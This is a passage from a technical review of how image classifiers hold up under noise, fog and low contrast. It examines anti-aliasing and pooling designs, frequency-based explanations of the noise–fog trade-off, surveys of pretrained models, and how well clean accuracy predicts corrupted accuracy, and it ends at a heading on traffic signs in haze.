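According to *WaveCNet* (2021), a longer version of the wavelet study, wavelets account for 2.8% of the multiplications and additions in the modified ResNet-101, 5.1% in ResNet-50 and 10.9% in ResNet-18. The calculation treats each filter as a full matrix, so a direct implementation of a short filter would need fewer operations.

Content-adaptive filters add much more computing time. Zou and colleagues measured 6.4 milliseconds per image for ResNet-101 with them, against 4.3 without. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, these filters raised training time per epoch from 16.3 minutes to 24.9, while DAB-pool and AA-ReLU raised it to 22.6. FLC Pooling lengthened adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by 26% but made no measurable difference on ImageNet. Polyphase sampling adds no weights, but the network has to compute a strided convolution at every position before selecting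 which values to keep. Re-estimating statistics needs no retraining, but a camera system has to collect suitable images first, and its output for one image then depends on the others.

| Design | Mechanism | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelet downsampling | Keeps the smooth quarter of each map | Noise CE down 4 to 9; fog and contrast down 2 to 5 in four networks, probably no gain in ResNet-50 |
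| Content-adaptive filters | Predicts a blur for each position | Error down 3.6 points on noise, 4.2 in fog, 1.2 on contrast |
| DAB-pool with AA-ReLU | Blurs more in deeper layers and limits large values | Error down 7.5 points on noise, 6.2 in fog, 1.5 on contrast, against a doubtful baseline |
| FLC Pooling and ASAP | Remove all frequencies above the limit | Average corrupted accuracy up 0 to 3 points on CIFAR-10; no separate figures |
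| Polyphase sampling | Chooses the sampling positions by their values | Exact shift invariance; no expected noise reduction |
| Re-estimated batch-normalisation statistics | Rescales channels to match the test images | ResNet-50's mCE down 14.5; in a retest on ResNet-101, average error up 1.1 points |

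## Experiments on the trade-off between noise and fog

Changes that protect a network from noise often make it worse in fog. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explain this by the spatial frequencies the network relies on. Much of the energy in noise is in fine detail, so a network that learns to resist noise comes to rely on coarse structure, which fog disturbs most. If this is right, blur-pooling should also raise errors in fog because it removes fine detail, but in Zhang's test it mostly did not.

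### Measuring frequency content and sensitivity

Yin and colleagues measure the frequency content of a corruption by subtracting the clean image from the corrupted one, decomposing the result into frequencies, and averaging the strength of each frequency over the validation images. They also compute the share of the difference's energy that remains after a filter removes the lowest frequencies. For the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, the filter keeps 27 × 27 of the 32 × 32 frequencies, so white noise would retain about 0.71 of its energy. Fog and contrast changes retain less because their energy is mostly at the lowest frequencies.

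For contrast, the label "low-frequency" can mislead. Subtracting the clean picture J from the faded one gives

I − J = −(1 − c)·(J − m)

which is a weak negative of the picture itself. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so this difference does too. But every wave, coarse or fine, loses the same fraction of its strength. ImageNet-C's fog also fades every wave equally, and then adds a cloud pattern that is mostly coarse. Only the cloud disturbs coarse structure more than fine detail.

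A second measurement, the Fourier heat map, shows which frequencies a network is sensitive to. Yin and colleagues add a single wave to every test image, record the error rate, and repeat this for each frequency and direction. On ImageNet the wave's typical size is 0.07 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale, slightly less than the mildest noise in ImageNet-C, but some waves cut accuracy to below 30%. An ordinary network is highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise makes it far less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones.

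### Gains on noise, losses in fog

The trade-off can be large. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier result from Ford and colleagues, in which adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast setting of CIFAR-10-C (the corrupted version of CIFAR-10) from 85.66% to 55.29%. In Yin and colleagues' own experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on low contrast, averaged over all five severities, from 82.3% to 77.0%, and training with Gaussian noise lowered it to 57.0%.

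They also put filters in front of the network during both training and testing. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet images, averaged over five severity levels.

| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2% | 44.9% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 44.5% |
| Training with Gaussian noise | 74.3% | 69.6% | 52.9% | 47.4% | 35.8% |
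| Low-pass filter on the image | 70.8% | 49.0% | 58.0% | 40.3% | 34.7% |
| High-pass filter on the image | 75.0% | 39.8% | 44.1% | 64.6% | 49.1% |
| AutoAugment | 77.3% | 58.0% | 54.1% | 65.3% | 56.6% |

The low-pass filter gains 4 points on noise and 8 on blur but loses 17 in fog and 10 on low contrast. Lower clean accuracy accounts for about 5 points of each loss. The gain on noise is small given that the filter removes about 80% of the noise's standard deviation. Training on noise gains 25 points without any filter, so most of that gain probably comes from learning to tolerate noise, not just from ignoring fine detail.

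The high-pass filter has the opposite effect. On ImageNet it gains 7 points in fog and 5 on low contrast, although the paper's text describes it as harmful on every corruption, which is true on CIFAR-10. This very mild filter removes one row and one column of the 224 × 224 frequencies, which hold the average brightness and the waves that run exactly across or down the picture. Haze and contrast reduction both add a constant to the image, A·(1 − t) or (1 − c)·m, and removing the average brightness removes that constant. The filter can't restore the faded contrast, but the change in overall brightness no longer affects the network as well.

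These accuracies are not comparable with official ImageNet-C scores, because Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory, using code from TensorFlow's dataset library, and did not compress the images. Their ordinary ResNet-50 has a fog error of 42.9%, which converts to a corruption error (CE) of about 52. This is well below the published ResNet-50's score of 66, but close to the 51 scored by the unmodified network that Vasconcelos and colleagues trained for 180 epochs. The similarity strengthens the suspicion that Vasconcelos and colleagues' low fog scores come from test images that differ from the official ones.

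### Training on noise that resembles fog

If frequency fully explained the trade-off, training on noise with the same frequencies as fog should make a classifier more robust to fog. Yin and colleagues measured the average strength of each frequency component in CIFAR-10-C's fog, generated random noise with the same strengths, and added it to the training images.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
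|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.06% | 94.84% | 93.95% | 90.72% | 74.29% |
| Training on fog-like noise | 90.90% | 87.26% | 81.20% | 71.75% | 46.26% |

Accuracy on fog fell at every severity, by up to 28 points. The heat maps showed that the network had nevertheless become more tolerant of low-frequency waves, so tolerance of the waves that make up fog does not guarantee tolerance of fog itself.

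Yin and colleagues suggest that the two ends of the frequency spectrum are not symmetrical. Photographs hold most of their information at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail but still needs coarse structure. That explains why the training might fail to help, but less clearly why it did so much damage. Another possible reason, based on the fog formula, is that fog fades the picture as well as adding a cloud, whereas the artificial noise leaves the picture at full contrast. A network trained on this noise may learn to treat faint coarse variation as noise, and so disregard objects that fog has faded.

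A later experiment fits this explanation. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, took a ResNet-18 trained with AugMix and trained it further on images with altered contrast. Errors fell on fog, frost and brightness changes, and clean error stayed at 11.8% on a 100-category subset of ImageNet. Altering contrast teaches a network to recognise faded objects, even though it adds no fog to the images. Saikia and colleagues present the result as evidence against the view that low-frequency training does not help with low-frequency corruptions.

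Training on other corruptions can improve accuracy much less in fog than on noise. When Yin and colleagues trained on all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C except one and tested on the one left out, accuracy rose from 90.0% to 90.6% on fog, from 82.3% to 90.2% on contrast, and from 67.7% to 93.4% on shot noise. The gain on shot noise was no doubt partly because the training images included other kinds of noise.

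### Blurring the image and blurring inside the network

Applying a low-pass filter to the image lowered the accuracy of Yin and colleagues' ResNet-50 in fog by 17 points. Zhang put filters inside the same kind of network, and the change in fog error ranged from a 0.3-point increase to a 2.8-point decrease. The anti-aliased networks of Vasconcelos and colleagues scored within a point of their unmodified network. Both approaches weaken high frequencies, so the large difference in results needs an explanation.

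The harm done by low-pass filters depends partly on how much they remove. Yin's filter keeps 45 × 45 of the image's 224 × 224 frequencies, or 4%, and discards wavelengths shorter than about ten pixels. It lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. A mild blur is far less harmful, at least on clean photographs. Vasconcelos and colleagues blurred the image itself by placing small filters directly before the first convolution. A filter 3 pixels wide lowered accuracy from 76.49% to 76.18%, and one 7 pixels wide lowered it to 75.45%. They did not report results in fog for these networks.

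It also matters whether blurring comes before or after the convolution and ReLU. Take a fine texture with pixel values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Blurring it with the weights 1, 2, 1 gives 0.5 everywhere, and a kernel that subtracts each pixel from the next then gives zero. A blank wall also gives zero, so no later layer can distinguish the two. Applying the kernel first gives 1, −1, 1, −1, which ReLU turns into 1, 0, 1, 0. Blurring that gives 0.5 everywhere, so the feature map loses the exact position of each stripe but still shows that a fine texture is present.

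The coarse cloud in ImageNet-C's fog hides fine texture less than it hides large shapes. Blurring the image removes this texture, which is the evidence the fog leaves most usable, whereas blurring a feature map can keep a useful summary of it. Real uniform haze has no cloud, so fine texture would not have this advantage there.

Smoothing inside a network can still do harm if it suppresses fine detail too early. Saikia and colleagues added a training penalty on the total variation of the first layer's feature maps, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring values:

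TV = Σ |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)| + |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)|

The penalty discourages the rapidly alternating response in the texture example. It improved results on noise and blur but worsened them on fog, contrast and brightness, and raised clean error from 11.8% to 14.8%. The distinction between outside and inside the network therefore does not fully explain why Yin's result differs from Zhang's.

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer another explanation, arguing that severe aliasing corrupts the whole spectrum, not only the high frequencies. A filter before each subsampling step therefore also protects coarse structure and could help with fog as well as noise. Blurring the input image doesn't have the same effect because ReLU creates new high frequencies later in the network.

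The mathematics is right, but there is little evidence that this protection matters in fog. If it did, filters should lower fog errors, but Vasconcelos and colleagues' anti-aliased networks had a fog CE of 50 or 51 after 90 epochs, compared with 51 for their unmodified network after 180. Fog errors clearly improved only when they combined the filters with data augmentation. The strength of Yin's filter and its position before the first kernel are enough to explain why it hurt performance. Separating the explanations would require training two versions of the same network, one with filters on the image and one with equally strong filters on the feature maps, and testing both in fog.

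### Removing one frequency band at a time

To support their view, Vasconcelos and colleagues divided the spectrum of each test image into 16 bands and removed one band at a time. All the networks, which had been trained on unfiltered images, lost the most accuracy when the lowest bands were missing. The anti-aliased network beat the ordinary one whichever band was missing, and tests with 8 and 32 bands gave similar results. A network trained with RandAugment did better than the ordinary one when the lowest frequencies were missing, but worse than all the others when any higher band was missing. Combining filters and RandAugment gave the best results overall.

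Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that anti-aliasing improves features across the whole spectrum. However, the anti-aliased network was already 0.4 points ahead on intact images. Removing a high-frequency band barely changes how most pictures look, so the network would probably stay ahead on images with those bands removed even if it were no more robust.

The test also does not predict robustness to noise. The RandAugment network did worst in most bands, yet it was much more robust than the ordinary network to both noise and fog. Removing a band shows how much a network relies on the information there, whereas noise leaves the information in place and adds something misleading to it.

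### Training for noise and fog together

Varied augmentation can avoid the trade-off. AutoAugment without its brightness and contrast operations raised the accuracy of Yin and colleagues' ResNet-50 by 13 points on noise, 8 on fog, 12 on low contrast and 1 on clean images. Training with Gaussian noise still gave much better results on noise alone.

Saikia and colleagues instead train two specialist networks and average their predictions. One trains on noise and blur with the total-variation penalty, and the other on contrast changes. Both start from networks trained with strong general augmentation. The fairest comparison is with two identical networks that each train on noise, blur and contrast. The errors on the 100-category subset were as follows (corrupted error here is a plain average, not divided by AlexNet's error).

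| Pair of networks | Clean error | Corrupted error |
|---|---|---|
| Both trained with AugMix only | 10.9% | 39.1% |
| Both also trained on noise, blur and contrast | 11.0% | 29.0% |
| One specialist for noise and blur, one for contrast | 11.4% | 28.4% |
| The same specialists, with the total-variation penalty | 11.7% | 25.9% |

Specialisation alone lowers corrupted error by only 0.6 points. Most of the improvement comes from the extra training images, and most of the rest from the penalty. The test also includes Gaussian noise, blur and contrast changes, so these scores don't show how well the two networks would handle unfamiliar corruptions. Running two networks doubles the computation.

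The pair did improve accuracy in real fog, which it had not trained on. Its error on vehicles and other objects cropped from foggy road photographs was 17.7%, compared with 19.0% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks trained with general augmentation only. When Saikia and colleagues used the same networks to locate objects in whole foggy scenes, the pair scored slightly worse than the ordinary ensemble (average precision of 24.9 against 25.4, where higher is better).

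Another approach is to train on waves of every frequency. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis, 2022) added random waves to the operations that AugMix mixes together. Average error fell from 10.9% to 9.9% on CIFAR-10-C and from 36.3% to 34.8% on CIFAR-100-C. On the most severe settings of CIFAR-100-C, results improved most for noise and digital corruptions but worsened for contrast and impulse noise, so the trade-off with contrast shrank but did not disappear.

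*Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024) adds a different random wave to each colour channel. It gives the altered images their own batch-normalisation layers during training, so that they do not distort the statistics for ordinary images. ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 68.0, and its clean accuracy rose from 75.6% to 76.5%. In ResNet-18, mCE fell from 84.7 to 81.0 with the separate layers but only to 84.4 without them. The largest gains were again on noise, so the lower average is weak evidence of improvement on fog.

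### Newer tests of the frequency account

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that there can be a trade-off between robustness to noise and robustness to fog, but the simple explanation for it now looks weaker. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the Zhang of the blur-pooling paper) trained vision transformers on half-resolution images for the first three quarters of training, then on full-resolution images. In a separate test, they replaced a random patch of each full-resolution image with noise. The table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories.

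| Training | Clean | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 250 epochs | 78.6% | 32.1% | 47.1% | 51.5% |
| Half resolution first, 200 epochs | 78.4% | 29.6% | 48.2% | 55.2% |
| Ordinary, 200 epochs | 73.5% | 21.7% | 38.4% | 45.8% |
| With noise patches, 200 epochs | 74.1% | 48.7% | 40.2% | 47.8% |

The network trained mostly on coarse images became better on low contrast and worse on noise, although one might expect it to rely on coarse structure and resist noise. The researchers think the final epochs made it depend more on fine detail. But they infer this from the pattern of errors that the frequency account is meant to explain, so these scores alone can't confirm it.

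Training with patches of noise raised accuracy by 27 points on noise and by almost 2 points each on fog and low contrast. Training with noise over the whole image had lowered the accuracy of Yin's ResNet-50 in fog by almost 10 points. Patches may do less harm because the rest of each image keeps its fine detail, so the network can still learn to use it. The networks and training methods in the two experiments differ too much to be sure.

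A preference for low frequencies doesn't always protect against noise either. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, suppressed high-frequency components in a network and helped it recognise low-resolution images, but made its accuracy fall faster than the baseline's under Gaussian noise. White noise also affects low frequencies, and the paper suggests that the network had lost the redundant features that could have compensated. Ranabhat and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their blur-based training penalty also lowered accuracy on noisy images.

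Relying on coarse structure still looks harmful in fog. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that depend on texture, such as recognising fabrics and types of ground, in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*. Networks based most of their decisions on a few low frequencies, although higher ones were more informative. Even ImageNet-C's mildest fog cut accuracy by up to 70%. Removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test images improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. Some of this gain may come from removing the fog itself, because Şirin and colleagues filtered the test images after adding it.

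Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. A network's accuracy on low-pass-filtered images, relative to its clean accuracy, had no meaningful correlation with its overall robustness. Some ability to use high frequencies was associated with better robustness, up to a point. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) cites the study as evidence that several explanations based on preferences of this kind fail in large comparisons. But Gavrikov and Keuper average over many corruptions, so a preference that helped with noise and hurt in fog could show no correlation with overall robustness.

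## Surveys of many trained models, and whether clean accuracy predicts accuracy on degraded images

Most of the experiments so far changed one network and compared it with its original version. A survey instead takes networks others have already trained and looks for features the robust ones share. It covers many more designs, but the networks differ in many ways at once, so it is harder to tell which differences affect robustness.

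### A survey of 1,174 networks in noise

Kim and colleagues measured the ImageNet accuracy of all 1,174 pretrained models in timm, a public library of image classifiers, on clean images and on images with added Gaussian noise. The noise's standard deviation ranged from 0.20, just above ImageNet-C's third severity level, to 0.44, beyond its fifth.

They ranked the models by accuracy before and after adding noise, and used the change in rank as their measure of robustness. A model that moves from 50th place to 20th counts as robust. Comparing similar models then gave four patterns. Models rose in the ranking, or fell less, if they had:

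- a wider kernel in the first layer, which in a vision transformer means larger patches
- smaller input images, such as 224 pixels on a side instead of 384
- average pooling instead of max-pooling
- ordinary supervised training instead of CLIP, a method that learns from images paired with captions.

Their theorems on filtering and pooling predict the first three. The effect of input size is clearest in the original ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. Raising its input from 224 to 384 pixels lifts clean accuracy from 81.79% to 84.20% but lowers noisy accuracy from 60.91% to 54.91%. A manufacturer choosing between these two versions by clean accuracy would pick the one that does worse on noisy images.

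The effect is much smaller in most pairs. Kim and colleagues' main table contains 12 pairs of transformers that differ only in input size. The larger input raised clean accuracy in all 12 and lowered noisy accuracy in nine, but the median change in noisy accuracy was only −0.3 points. The gap between clean and noisy accuracy still grew in every pair.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to the smoothing that occurs when an image is shrunk. That smoothing can't remove noise added afterwards, and they don't report whether they added the noise before or after shrinking the images.

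### Rank and accuracy can disagree

The change in rank is misleading for patch size. These three versions of ViT-B were all pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset and take 224-pixel images.

| Patch size | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Points lost | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 85.80% | 73.50% | 12.3 | 27 |
| 16 pixels | 84.53% | 71.19% | 13.3 | 65 |
| 32 pixels | 80.71% | 65.31% | 15.4 | 327 |

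The network with 32-pixel patches is by far the most robust when robustness is measured by rank, and Kim and colleagues recommend it. Yet its accuracy on noisy images is the lowest and drops by the most points. Their main table includes nine pairs of networks that differ only in patch size. The network with larger patches is less accurate on noisy images in all nine pairs, and its accuracy drops by fewer points in only four.

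Models that start low in the ranking can gain more places. The 32-pixel version started in 719th place and could rise by up to 718 places, whereas the 8-pixel version started in 145th and could rise by at most 144. Accuracies are also unevenly spaced, so the same gain in accuracy can move one model up more places than another. In the clean ranking, 0.6 points separate 203rd place from 257th, a gap of 54 places, but 1.2 points separate 1,075th from 1,101st, a gap of only 26.

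Kim and colleagues defend the measure by showing that, if accuracy falls linearly as noise increases, a model's change in rank counts the models it overtakes because they lose accuracy faster. The mathematics is right, but the count depends on which other models are in the library. A network ranked among fragile ones can gain hundreds of places while losing more accuracy than a better network that gains few.

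The choice of robustness measure can also reverse a ranking. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) tests how well features from large vision models match points between two images. Under adverse conditions, features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, kept 92% of their clean score, compared with 88% for the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. Stable Diffusion still scored higher on average under those conditions.

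Differences in training are another problem for the survey. The main table has five supervised ViT-B models with the same architecture, 16-pixel patches and 224-pixel inputs, but their accuracy on noisy images ranges from 57.1% to 74.5%. That gap is wider than the effect of patch size or input size in any of the matched pairs above. Families of networks usually have different training recipes, so when comparing them it is easy to mistake an effect of training for one of architecture.

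### Controlled tests on ResNet-50

Kim and colleagues therefore trained ResNet-50 themselves, on five sets of 7,000 to 16,000 photographs, with five runs for each setting. Wider first-layer kernels and smaller images again improved accuracy on noisy images. This is better evidence than the rankings because they kept the training recipe the same and measured accuracy.

The kernel result can be consistent with the poor accuracy of transformers with large patches, because a transformer's patch size sets both the kernel's width and its stride. Increasing the patch size from 16 to 32 pixels averages over more noise, but it also cuts the number of patches from 196 to 49, so the network loses detail. A ResNet's first kernel can be made wider without increasing its stride.

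They also replaced the max-pooling step near the input. The table gives accuracy on noisy test images.

| Photographs | Max-pooling | Plain subsampling | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8% | 42.3% | 49.3% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 57.2% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 27.3% | 24.7% | 43.1% |
| Birds | 26.1% | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| Cars | 42.2% | 46.9% | 51.2% |

Average pooling was best on all five, but the gain varied greatly. It was 15.8 points on aircraft, far more than the spread of about 3 points between runs, and 0.7 points on birds, which could be chance. In ResNet-50-D, a variant with different first layers, the same change gained 13.3 points on aircraft, 5.1 on birds and only 0.5 on cars. Clean accuracy in that variant changed by at most 1.6 points, so the gains on noisy images did not come from a generally better network.

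The middle column helps to explain why average pooling works. Max-pooling pushes noisy values upward and plain subsampling does not, but the two did about equally well overall. So the benefit seems to come from averaging, and the upward bias may do little harm by itself. That is encouraging for Zhang's version of blur-pooling, which takes the maximum and then averages.

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that filters improved clean accuracy most in the strided skip connections. ResNet-50-C and ResNet-50-D have the same first layers, but in these connections C downsamples with a strided 1×1 convolution and D uses average pooling. D was more accurate in noise on all five sets, by 1.3 to 12.7 points. ResNet-50-S, which differs from C only in having first layers twice as wide, was 8 to 21 points worse than C. None of the survey's four patterns covers the width of the first layers, although it had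 a larger effect than average pooling on most of the sets.

### CLIP and the scale of the input

CLIP-trained transformers fell in the survey's rankings, by 74 to 158 places for ViT-B with 16-pixel patches and 224-pixel inputs. Kim and colleagues attribute this mainly to normalisation, which subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides the result by a fixed standard deviation before the first layer. CLIP divides by about 0.27 and many supervised transformers by 0.5, so the same noise is almost twice as large when it enters a CLIP network.

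Dividing by CLIP's constants instead of 0.5 makes both the image and the noise almost twice as large, so the signal-to-noise ratio is the same. Their theorem limits only the worst possible response to a disturbance, so it can't show that typical accuracy must fall. The experiment is more convincing. They fine-tuned six CLIP transformers on the pet photographs with each set of constants. Dividing by 0.5 instead of CLIP's values raised these models' accuracy on noisy images by 6 to 22 points, while two supervised transformers gained about a point or less.

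Dividing by a larger number also halves the contrast that reaches the first layer. A network trained further in this way might therefore be less accurate on faded images, or it might adapt. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only Gaussian noise, so their results don't show which happens.

### Which networks cope with fog and low contrast

The theory gives little reason to expect the survey's patterns to hold in fog, because averaging doesn't restore contrast. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) is the one broad test of patch size and resolution on other corruptions, and its results were in the opposite direction to the survey's. It compared versions of CLIP on six kinds of images, using corruptions that a language model chose to suit each kind, regularly including changes of contrast and brightness. Smaller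 patches and higher resolution sometimes made the networks more robust, though the effect varied between kinds of image. The result for patch size contradicts the rankings of Kim and colleagues but agrees with their accuracies.

*Later Is Better* (Cha, Yoon and Lee, 2026) reports results separately for each corruption. It studies token merging, which speeds up a transformer by combining similar patches inside the network. The figures below are for two supervised transformers at ImageNet-C's highest severity, with most of the merging in late layers. In a similar network, this merging lowered average accuracy by only 0.2 points.

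| Corruption, severity 5 | ViT-S (smaller) | ViT-B (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.4% | 56.3% |
| Fog | 46.4% | 64.5% |
| Contrast | 16.3% | 32.4% |
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | 39.5% | 55.0% |

The larger network is better on all three, but low contrast is the hardest of the 15 corruptions for both networks. That is disappointing, because transformers rescale each patch by its own statistics, which should undo part of the fading. The reason may be rounding in the image files, which rescaling can't undo.

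A model with a higher average accuracy can still fail almost completely on one corruption. Cha and colleagues also fine-tuned two transformers, DeiT-S and ViT-S, to recognise 555 bird species. The two models have the same size and architecture but were pretrained differently. At severity 5, DeiT-S was more accurate in noise (24.9% against 16.0%) and fog (46.1% against 39.4%), and had a higher mean accuracy over 15 corruptions (33.7% against 31.8%). But on low-contrast images it scored only 2.2%, while ViT-S scored 19.4%.

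A model's score in fog also depends on how the fog is simulated. The ImageNet-3DCC benchmark estimates the distance of each point in an image and makes the fog thicker farther away. ViT-S scored 32.0% in its most severe fog, compared with 46.4% in the most severe fog of ImageNet-C. The two fogs also differ in strength, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of distance alone, but a fog score from ImageNet-C still can't replace one from a more realistic simulation.

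Transformers look much more robust than older convolutional networks. Averaged over all corruptions and severities, DeiT-S with late merging scores 57.2% and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 39.2%, although their clean accuracies differ by only 3.6 points. But DeiT's training includes strong augmentation, and better training also helps ResNet-50. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, found that a network's first layers are most stable under corruption early in training. Partway through training, they reset these layers to an earlier state and then let them change only slowly. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C to 43.1%, or 46.5% with an improved training recipe. Changes to training alone therefore closed about 7 of the 18 points between the two networks.

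CLIP allows a fairer comparison, because OpenAI trained both convolutional (ResNet) and transformer versions on the same 400 million captioned images. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) altered images in nine ways, including noise, fog and contrast changes. They measured how far each change moved a network's embedding, the list of numbers it uses to represent an image. In two pairs of similarly sized networks, the transformer's embeddings moved less than the ResNet's for every kind of change. Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the movement, which matters because a network could keep its embeddings stable by ignoring the image.

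*SwordBench* reports that only Gaussian and shot noise consistently reduced accuracy across the CLIP networks it tested. A result for one CLIP model in fog or at low contrast may therefore not apply to another.

The evidence on recent self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, consists mostly of average scores. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the best ImageNet-C robustness of any self-supervised network in its comparison. The test divided each image into about 1,024 patches, five times the usual 196. High resolution evidently doesn't rule out good average robustness, although in the survey's matched pairs it tended to increase the accuracy lost to noise.

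### Why fog does little harm in some tests

In some tests, fog barely affects performance. *COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026) corrupted 2,026 photographs of camouflaged animals and other hidden objects. The task is segmentation rather than classification, so the model marks the pixels that belong to the object. The Dice score measures how well the marked area overlaps the true one, with 1 for a perfect match.

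SINet-v2, one of the four models, scored 0.734 on clean images, 0.730 in fog and 0.729 at reduced contrast. In Gaussian noise its score fell to 0.566, a relative loss of 22.8%. Sayem reports that models keep 97% of their clean score in fog, and the detailed results range from 96% to 99%.

The main reason for the difference from ImageNet-C is probably that the fog is much thinner.

| Setting, mildest to most severe | COD10K-C | ImageNet-C |
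|---|---|---|
| Contrast left by fog | 88% to 56% | 40% to 25% |
| Contrast left by contrast reduction | 85% to 30% | 40% to 5% |
| Noise, standard deviation | 0.03 to 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.38 |

The thickest fog in COD10K-C leaves more contrast than the thinnest fog in ImageNet-C. It fades an object as much as 19 m of fog would when visibility is 100 m. It is also a uniform white layer, without the cloud pattern that ImageNet-C adds.

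The noise is also weaker than ImageNet-C's, yet it does far more damage than the fog. This makes sense for camouflaged objects, which differ from their background mainly in fine texture and faint edges. Light fog fades these details slightly, while noise covers them. Sayem gives a similar explanation and adds that batch normalisation makes networks partly insensitive to contrast, but this is doubtful for networks that use stored statistics, as trained networks normally do.

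Cha and colleagues tested VideoMAE, a transformer that recognises actions in video, on corrupted clips. Its accuracy was 76.8% on clean clips. At the highest severity, it fell to 73.1% with low contrast, 68.0% with fog and 51.7% with shot noise. But on ImageNet-C, low contrast was the hardest corruption for the two transformers above. A claim that a network tolerates fog is therefore of little use unless it specifies how much contrast the fog left.

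### What clean accuracy predicts

Across networks, clean accuracy is a useful but imperfect guide to accuracy in noise. For the 29 transformers in the main table of Kim and colleagues, the correlation between the two is 0.79, so clean accuracy accounts for about 62% of the variation in noisy accuracy. On average, each extra point of clean accuracy comes with about 2.2 extra points in noise. The more accurate networks also tend to lose fewer points in noise, though this correlation is weaker (−0.58).

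This figure applies only to noise, and the strength of the relationship depends on the test. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) finds a correlation of 0.99 between accuracy on ImageNet and on close copies of it, but only about 0.6 for sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult photographs. For models that answer questions about images, *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which accuracy and robustness correlated only weakly.

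A network's outputs on clean images can help predict its accuracy on degraded images, beyond what its clean accuracy predicts. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) scores a network by comparing its outputs for pairs of clean photographs. The score is high if two photographs from the same category produce similar outputs and two from different categories do not. Among 27 ImageNet networks, this score predicted accuracy on ImageNet-C even after controlling for clean accuracy, with a partial correlation of 0.66.

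Two networks can have similar clean accuracy but very different accuracy on corrupted images, and the one with higher clean accuracy can do worse on them. In the tests by Cha and colleagues, the supervised ViT-B averaged 55.0% at severity 5 and a CLIP-trained ViT-B averaged 45.1%. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, the same CLIP network had a clean accuracy of 85.3%, slightly higher than every supervised ViT-B with the same patch and input size.

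A correlation across networks also can't establish what a single design change will do. The original ViT-B gained 2.4 points of clean accuracy when its input was enlarged to 384 pixels. Based on the trend across the 29 transformers, its accuracy in noise should have risen by about 5.4 points, but it fell by 6.0. Much of the trend comes from differences in network size, training data and augmentation among the networks in the table. These can all raise clean and noisy accuracy together, but they stay the same when only the input is enlarged.

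In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on images with gradually changing conditions, larger versions of a transformer called DeiT3 were more accurate on the altered images. But the correlation between size and accuracy on these images became negative (−0.36) after controlling for clean accuracy. The larger versions did better because they were better classifiers in general, and their size gave no additional protection.

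Changes to training can also improve robustness with little or no gain in clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues stopped updating the first layers of MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, early in training. This lowered its mean corruption error on a 100-category version of ImageNet-C from 95.8 to 92.8, while its clean accuracy fell from 84.6% to 84.2%. In Sayem's experiments, leaving corrupted images out of training lowered one model's average score on corrupted images from 0.632 to 0.591, but its clean score only from 0.685 to 0.683.

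Blur-pooling typically adds about one percentage point to ResNet-50's clean accuracy. Given that increase, the trend across transformers would predict a gain of about two points on noisy images, but it gives no estimate for fog or low contrast. Direct tests by Zhang and by Vasconcelos and colleagues found gains of about 1 to 5 points on noisy images. Only comparisons with a baseline from the same codebase isolate the effect of the filters.

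## Tests on traffic signs and driving scenes

An ImageNet photograph usually shows one large object near the centre, whereas a driving system has to recognise several small objects at different distances, and so through different amounts of haze. Researchers test different parts of this task. In classification tests, a network has to name a sign already cropped from the picture. In detection tests, it has to draw a box around every vehicle in a scene. A few tests assess driving behaviour by comparing the path a model plans with the path the car took. A ten-point drop in one kind of test doesn't correspond to any particular drop in another.

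*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which introduces a large set of sign images from around the world, warns that high benchmark accuracy does not guarantee reliable recognition in real driving.

### Traffic signs in haze

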